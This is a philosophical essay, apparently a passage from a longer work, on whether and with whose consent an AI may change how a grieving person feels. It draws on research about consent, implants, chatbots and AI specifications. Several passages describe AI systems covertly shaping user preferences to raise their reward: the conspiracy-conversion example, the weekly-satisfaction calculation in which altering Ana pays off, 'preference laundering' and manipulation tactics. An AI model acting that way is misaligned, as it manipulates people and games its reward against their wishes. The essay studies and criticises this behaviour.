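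An earlier experiment by Weijers comes closer to isolating the effect of familiarity. 60% of students thought a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine should connect, compared with 48% when the stranger had no such history. The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 25. Familiarity therefore seems to explain some of the refusal, but probably not most of it. Weijers concludes that his improved scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories like hedonism.

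The reasons students gave also matter for Ana. Some said they couldn't plug in because of their responsibilities to other people, but that reason wouldn't count against decoupling. About a third of those who refused had ignored part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. That worry is a mistake in a thought experiment, but it would be sensible if a real AI offered to alter Ana's brain.

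### Should grief hurt more?

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to detect status quo bias without a survey. It describes an experiment in which students were randomly given either a mug or a bar of chocolate and could then swap. About half should have preferred the other gift, but around 90% kept what they had.

Bostrom and Ord applied their test to intelligence, but it works for any quantity that we could raise or lower, including grief. If someone thinks that lowering the quantity would be bad, we ask whether raising it would be good. If they think both changes would be bad, they have to explain why the present level is the best one nearby. Otherwise we should suspect that they prefer it only because it is what we have. Hardly anyone thinks that Ana's life would be better if her grief were at −50 instead of −40, so anyone who also objects to −30 has to explain why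 −40 is better than both.

They consider four kinds of answer. The first is that evolution has already set unpleasant feelings at the best level. This answer is weak in this case because evolution selects for having descendants rather than for living well, as Pearce also says. Another is that the change itself would be difficult. People might have to learn new ways of comforting and forgiving one another, but they would only have to do this once, and the benefit would be permanent.

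A third answer, which is Yudkowsky's concern, is that the change is risky. This answer succeeds only if the expected harm is greater than the expected benefit, and unexpected effects can be good as well as bad. The last answer is that a big enough change might turn Ana into somebody else. Bostrom and Ord reply that children change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

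Someone who believes in fitting emotions can also answer that the best level of grief is the one that matches the loss, and that people's natural levels can't all be right. The widowed people in Moller's review ranged from hardly depressed to never recovering. Unless their losses differed just as widely, many of them must have grieved too much or too little.

Bostrom and Ord also have a *double* reversal test, which we can adapt to Ana. Suppose a pollutant in the water makes everyone's grief hurt more, so that hers goes from −40 to −50. Doctors give everybody a permanent treatment that brings hers back to −40. Years later the pollutant disappears, and Ana's grief is about to ease to −30. Almost nobody would say the government should put the pollutant back. But then −30 seems at least as good as −40, and that should have been true even if the water had always been clean.

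The test covers only consequences, and Bostrom and Ord allow for other moral objections. Ana might think she owes her sister some pain regardless of the consequences. She would still have to explain why she owes 40 points of pain rather than 30.

None of this shows that her grief should go to 0 or +60. Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, since it is less surprising for the best level to lie somewhere within a wide range. Zero may also be a special point. Someone can consistently hold that −30 is better than −40 and that −5 is better than −30, but that grief should always hurt a little.

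### Agony and ordinary sorrow

The theories disagree about Ana's ache on a quiet Sunday, but they agree much more about agony. Hedonists consider it the worst thing there is. Desire theorists agree, because people in agony nearly always want it to stop. Hawkins finds it hard to imagine anyone welcoming pain that is both extreme and long-lasting. Agony also destroys most of what is on an objective list, because people who can think of nothing but their pain can't enjoy a friend's company or finish a book.

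Hurka and Brady also have good reasons to agree. Hurka holds that a person's attitude to an evil matters less than the evil itself, so the value of being pained by a death can't justify unlimited pain. Brady values suffering for the virtues it makes possible, but suffering that breaks people leaves them less able to be patient or kind. LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield believe pain is bad only because of its effects, but the effects of agony are usually terrible.

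This agreement supports Yudkowsky's compromise, but it doesn't establish how unpleasant feelings should be allowed to get. Suppose the AI let no feeling fall below −30. Ana's grief would ease from −40 to −30, but a loss that would once have felt like −50 would also feel like −30, and she could no longer feel which was worse. The AI could avoid this by halving only the part of each feeling below −20. Her grief would still ease to −30, but the greater loss would feel like −35, so she could still feel that it was worse.

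Suffering can also be destructive because of how long it lasts, not only how intense it is. Ana might come through three weeks at −40 without lasting damage, yet be worn out by three years at −25. An AI designed to spare her only destructive suffering would have to track how long the pain lasted and whether she could still sleep, work and enjoy her nephew's company. If she could do all of that but was still sad every Sunday, hedonists would want the AI to keep reducing her sadness, Hurka would see some value in the sadness that remained, and Hawkins would want to know how Ana felt about it.

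## Who may decide to change how someone feels?

If the AI takes the hurt out of Ana's grief on Monday and she says on Friday that she is glad, the change may have caused her gladness as well as her relief. This makes her opinion of the change harder to rely on.

### A change that approves itself

Carruthers holds that people judge an option partly by how they feel when they imagine it. Before the change, Ana imagines standing at the grave without hurting and feels ashamed. If the AI softens her shame as well as her grief, the same thought will no longer bother her, and she will have lost the feeling most likely to make her object. Even if her shame is intact, reversing the change would mean choosing pain, which few people would do once they are comfortable.

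Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, criticises the step from "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it". A girl who has a baby at fifteen will probably love the child and be glad he exists, though it might have been wiser to wait. Her gladness comes from an attachment that her choice created.

Ana could ask people who have already had the change. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), Harman argues that a woman who can't imagine motherhood can still choose it rationally by relying on what others say about it. She considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are thinking of how glad they are that their children exist. Ana's witnesses would have a similar problem, since the change may have shaped their opinion of it. People who had the change and then reversed it would be better witnesses.

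People's approval of a change to how they feel might be weak evidence that it helped them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the change helps half the people who have it and harms the other half. Afterwards, 95% of those it helped are glad, but so are 90% of those it harmed. Among the people who are glad, the share it helped is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or 51%, barely more than the original 50%. Among those who regret it, the share is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), or 33%. Regret would therefore be better evidence of harm than approval would be of benefit.

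An earlier refusal can be just as weak. A woman who has been depressed since she was twelve may turn down treatment because she can't picture life without depression. Someone who grew up in Pearce's world would probably refuse to start suffering for the same reason. The reversal test gives a general reason to distrust people's attachment to the level of feeling they already have.

### Four standards for one decision

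Suppose Ana tells a friend that she would never want painless grief. Later, her sister falls ill and dies. By the third week after the death, Ana is begging the AI for relief, and it removes the hurt. A year later she is glad it did.

If the standard is *prior consent*, the AI needs to know which of Ana's earlier wishes to follow. In January she was calm but had no idea what the grief would be like, and in the third week she knew exactly what it was like but was desperate. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives a similar example. Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to forget that and order her a burger, so the assistant can respect her first wish only by overriding her present one.

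Carroll and colleagues also study an AI that always serves a person's initial preferences, which is close to prior consent. One drawback is *lock-in*, where the AI holds people to wishes they might have outgrown. A therapy chatbot that learned Charlie's preferences when he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought would keep encouraging those patterns. The AI could also steer people into lives they want but would hate. Derek, whom they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet, so the AI would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable. Similarly, an AI that served only what Ana wanted in January would leave her hurting for years after she had changed her mind.

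*Later approval* avoids lock-in, but it rewards the AI for producing the approval. Carroll and colleagues call the corresponding rule, which judges everything by the person's final preferences, a "carte blanche" for influence. They think the usual way of training chatbots resembles this rule, because people rate an answer after reading it, so flattery can earn a good rating.

We could require *approval from both sides* of the change. Carroll and colleagues propose a strict version. Let θ stand for a state of mind that Ana could come to be in, π for what the AI plans to do, and π₀ for doing nothing. The AI may go ahead only if

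EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ

Here EU_θ is the total value that Ana would expect from a plan if she judged it in state θ. The test covers states she might have been in as well as those she was in. It is stricter than asking Ana in the third week and again a year later, when she would say yes both times, first from desperation and then perhaps because of the change itself. But the plan fails if there is even one possible state in which Ana wants to hurt for her sister. Carroll and colleagues accept that doing nothing may often be the only plan that passes, in which case Ana gets no relief, however badly she needs it.

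### What a wiser Ana would want

The remaining standard is what Ana *would want if she were better informed*. Its most ambitious form is *coherent extrapolated volition*, which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed as a goal for a very powerful AI. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. It is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's *volition*. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what we would want if we knew more, could think faster, were closer to the people we would like to be and had matured together, so far as our wishes would then agree.

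He names three things that can go wrong, and Ana's case could have all of them:

- *Spread* means that the prediction is uncertain. A better-informed Ana might keep the hurt in half of the AI's forecasts and give it up in the other half.
- *Muddle* means that her wishes contradict one another. While she hurts, she may want it to stop, and once it has stopped, she may want it back.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to Ana as she is now. She would grasp at once that she wants to sleep better, but she might find a far wiser Ana's view of grief incomprehensible.

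Yudkowsky wants such an AI to heed a predicted "no" more readily than it acts on a predicted "yes". In his example, the AI predicts an 80% chance that we would value cheesecake enormously after growing almost beyond recognition, for reasons we can't now understand. That prediction is a reason to stop anyone from destroying all cheesecake, but not a reason to fill our lives with it now. Similarly, if there were an 80% chance that a wiser Ana would treasure her hurt, the AI should avoid destroying her capacity for it, but needn't make her suffer in the meantime.

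The self-approval problem also arises in the prediction. To be fully informed, the imagined Ana has to know what painless grief is like. If she can learn that only by feeling it, a description won't fully inform her, so the AI must imagine her after the change, when her approval is suspect. The AI could imagine her trying both states and then choosing, but it would still have to decide which state she should be in when she chooses.

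Carroll and colleagues class this proposal with others that pick one set of preferences as the correct one, and point out that picking it is itself a moral choice. Yudkowsky's proposal also depends on what most people would agree on. Cultures differ over how much to avoid sadness, so there may be no such agreement about grief. If there isn't, he would have the AI leave the options open. In a later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he recommends the proposal only to people who are "extremely confident" that they can give an AI complicated goals. Between friends, he thinks nobody should act on a guess about what the other person wants unless that person would readily agree with it.

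### Why an AI might change the person

An AI can have a reason to change people even if nobody intended that. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. He rates the first one at −100, but it converts him, and he rates each later one at +100. If the AI maximises the total of the ratings he gives at the time, its best strategy is to convert him, as long as it plans at least three steps ahead.

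Suppose an AI's reward is Ana's weekly satisfaction, which she reports on a scale from 0 to 10. If it runs errands and helps her nephew with his applications, she reports 5 every week. If it changes her feelings without asking, she is furious and reports 0 in the first week, but reports 9 in every later week. After two weeks, helping has earned more total reward, 10 to 9. After three weeks, changing her feelings has earned more, 18 to 15, and after a year the totals are 459 to 260.

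Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after switching to the second. If the person's long-run average satisfaction would be higher after the switch than the AI could ever make it otherwise, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the switch. Making the AI short-sighted only partly solves this, because some influence is rewarded immediately. For instance, a misleading headline gets a click today but loses the site its readers' trust later.

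We can't tell from the ratings alone that the influence is bad. Someone with severe depression might resent treatment at first and be grateful from then on, and their ratings would follow the same pattern as Bob's. Carroll and colleagues also make this point, and they conclude that each of the eight rules they compare either risks bad influence or is too cautious to be useful. They are still fairly hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

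If Ana's behaviour stays exactly the same, as in her original case, so do her reports, and an AI trained to raise those reports gains nothing by removing the hurt. It gains by changing what she says. It might get the highest score by making her indifferent, because she would stop complaining while the ache stayed at −40.

Later papers describe the danger more broadly and suggest limits. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shapes people's wishes to suit its own objectives and then appears to serve them. *Constructive Alignment* proposes a cap on such influence. At each time t, it compares the preferences a person is expected to have with the AI's influence, p_t, and those they would have had under some baseline, q_t. The distance between them is

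D_t = d(p_t, q_t)

One limit caps the total of these distances over a period, and another caps the change in a single step. An AI that changed Ana slightly each week would eventually reach the first limit, and one that changed her drastically overnight would exceed the second.

But preferences are hidden, so the proposal allows researchers to compare people's choices instead. Ana's choices don't change, so D_t would be zero, and an AI could remove all her unpleasant feelings without using any of its allowance. To protect her, a cap would have to limit changes in feelings as well as choices.

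### Implants that adjust themselves

Doctors already use devices that treat pain without waiting for the patient to ask. In spinal cord stimulation, an implant sends electrical pulses to the cord to relieve chronic pain. Older *open-loop* implants send pulses at a set strength, which becomes too strong or too weak when the patient moves and the cord shifts relative to the electrodes. A *closed-loop* implant records how the cord responds to each pulse and adjusts the next one.

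*Molecular and Cellular Mechanisms of Spinal Cord Stimulation* reports three-year results from EVOKE, a double-blind trial that compared closed-loop and open-loop implants. Pain fell by at least half in 77.6% of patients with closed-loop implants and 49.3% of those with open-loop ones. It fell by at least 80% in 49.3% and 31.3% of patients, respectively. The closed-loop implants kept the cord's response in the intended range about 94% of the time, compared with 46% for the open-loop ones. Both groups received stimulation, so the trial measured what the feedback adds but didn't compare stimulation with no treatment.

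This is still far from decoupling. The algorithm measures how nerve fibres respond to its own pulses. It doesn't detect pain, let alone unpleasantness, and the results are for pain relief as a whole.

Implants for depression come closer, because some respond to signs of a bad mood. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* describes one patient whose symptoms coincided with a pattern of fast activity in the amygdala. Whenever the implant detected this pattern, it stimulated the ventral striatum and the area around it, and the depression lifted quickly and stayed away. If Ana had such a device, it might treat a pang before she noticed it. She would have consented once, to the implant, and an algorithm would then decide when to change how she felt.

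The evidence on closed-loop stimulation is thin. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*, a review, found only five studies, each with one to five participants, and only one was about depression. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes an ongoing trial that should be more informative, because patients will receive closed-loop and fixed stimulation in random order without knowing which is on.

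Researchers can also track briefer feelings. According to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, Valerie Voon's team implanted electrodes in 26 people with depression that had resisted other treatment. Slow rhythms in one of the stimulated regions rose and fell with passing anxiety. The patients improved while everyone knew the current was on, so hope may explain some of the improvement. *Human intracranial signal stability tracks anatomical accuracy after electrode reimplantation* notes that blinded trials of deep brain stimulation for psychiatric illness have had mixed results.

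None of these devices separates the unpleasantness of a mood from the rest of it. A patient who recovers from depression usually thinks differently, sleeps better and does more. Patients hope for these changes, but together they are much broader than the change Ana's AI makes.

### Comfort from a chatbot

Far more people get emotional help from chatbots than from implants. In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built, in 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depressed users' scores on a 27-point questionnaire had fallen by about 6.1 points, compared with 2.6 points for people on a waiting list. Some of the difference may come from having something to talk to, since people on the waiting list were offered nothing.

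Everyday use is less closely supervised. In 2025, Anthropic found that about 2.9% of the conversations it analysed with its model Claude were for emotional support, personal advice or companionship. In the same year, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who chose to use it more each day were lonelier at the end, depended on it more and saw less of other people. Lonely people may turn to chatbots more, so this doesn't show that the chatbot made them lonely.

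A chatbot changes feelings indirectly, mostly by offering sympathy, distraction or another way to see things. Seeing things another way changes a person's beliefs as well as their feelings. If a chatbot persuades Ana that a serious quarrel with her sister was trivial, her guilt may ease because she now believes something false. A chatbot can also make someone feel worse on purpose. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) lists guilt, fear of missing out and appeals for sympathy among the tactics AI systems have used on people.

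### What separates help from manipulation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective that is hidden from them. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots, defines it as exploiting people's thoughts or feelings mainly to serve the system's or designer's goals rather than what users would want on reflection. An AI that secretly removed Ana's grief out of pure concern for her would be manipulating her on the first definition but possibly not on the second. Most people would object anyway, so good motives don't seem to be enough to justify it.

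A request from Ana helps justify the change, because it makes the change something she does rather than something that happens to her. The request counts for less if the AI prompted it. A doctor may tell a mourner once that a treatment exists, but an AI that raised the subject every night at three in the morning would eventually get the mourner to ask for it.

She also needs to understand what she is asking for, and a description of painless grief may not be enough. A trial period would let her experience it. In *Early outcomes with a flexible ECAP based closed loop*, a study of spinal implants, patients tried closed-loop and open-loop stimulation without knowing which was which, then said which period they preferred. Ana would presumably notice whether she was hurting, so her trial couldn't be blind, but she could still compare grief with and without the pain.

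The trial should end automatically. A change can be technically reversible but permanent in practice, because Ana would have to want the hurt back at a time when nothing made her want it. If the hurt returned automatically after two weeks, she could decide while hurting and remembering what it was like not to hurt. Even then, she might say yes to anything in the first month, so the AI should ask again when the grief has become bearable. If she said yes at that point, having recently known both states, her consent would be about as good as consent can get.

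Some things that happen during a trial can't be undone. *Responsible Personalisation* similarly notes that brief manipulation rarely changes people permanently but can affect decisions that do. Ana might sell her sister's house during a painless fortnight and be horrified when the hurt came back. She would be wise to put off such decisions until the trial is over.

Finally, she must still be able to refuse, even after she has agreed. The AI should not be able to weaken her wish to stop, and somebody else, perhaps her brother, should be able to check that she can still act on it. These conditions can't guarantee that she chooses well, but they make it much less likely that the only support for the change is approval that the change itself produced.

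Her nephew, who has lost his mother, is a harder case if he is too young to decide. A guardian could ask the AI to spare him the hurt. But if he grew up without it, his approval at twenty would mean very little, because he would hardly remember anything else. Temporary relief that let him sleep and go to school would be much easier for a guardian to defend than a permanent change, because only temporary relief would leave the decision to him.

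### Partners, colleagues and families

Other people may also care about what Ana chooses. Suppose her partner, Ruth, discovers that Ana has arranged never to hurt if Ruth dies or leaves. Ana would still nurse her, miss her and visit her grave. Ruth might be relieved, especially if she has stayed in an unhappy relationship only because she couldn't bear to hurt Ana. Or she might feel less important to Ana. Most people would think Ruth ought to know, since she is deciding how to spend her life partly based on what she means to Ana. It is harder to argue that she should have a veto. We don't let people forbid their partners to take antidepressants, and a right to be grieved for painfully would entitle Ruth to Ana's suffering.

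The pressure on Ana to have the change would grow if many other people had it. Suppose her firm gives everyone ten days off after a death in the family. The rule will probably survive if one colleague in twenty has painless grief, but if nineteen in twenty do, the firm may cut the leave to two days. Ana will then have to choose between working while she hurts and having a change she doesn't want. Nobody will have forced her, but refusing will be much harder. Relatives could also press her to refuse, by telling her that only a cold person would stop hurting.

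If the change makes life harder for people who refuse it, that is a reason to protect them, for instance by keeping bereavement leave the same for everyone. It isn't a good reason to ban the change, because nearly every useful treatment makes life a little harder for those who refuse it. Few dentists now expect to work on patients without an anaesthetic, but nobody thinks anaesthetics should therefore be illegal. There might also be too few people left who know what ordinary grief is like, which would make it harder for anyone to make an informed choice to feel it.

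### What AI developers promise

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its model, Claude, to give weight to users' long-term flourishing and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. It considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. By that standard, an AI that comforted Ana should also encourage her to ring her brother.

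Reflective endorsement is a sensible test for a chatbot that helps people write code, since such help hardly changes what they value. The test is less safe for an AI that can alter feelings, because the AI may also influence how people reflect on the change. Anthropic wants people to leave conversations "feeling better off". An AI could achieve this in ways that Ana would have refused, though the company rules out flattery and manipulation.

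In October 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises it around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The most relevant passage, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user could regret an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made.

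That rules out changing how someone feels without asking them, even if the AI predicts that they would approve later or that a wiser version of them would agree. Even if the AI were 99% sure that Ana would thank it, it would have to tell her so and wait for her answer. Mowshowitz summarises the position as warning people who are about to make a mistake and then letting them make it.

These documents state aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully live up to the Spec. Commercial pressure may also work against these aims. The Oversight Board's *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* objects that Anthropic doesn't explain how its commercial obligations fit with its ideals, and that being likeable also brings in engagement and money. A company that earned more whenever its customers felt better would have the same incentive as the AI that collects Ana's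 weekly scores, so it shouldn't be the only judge of whether she had really agreed.
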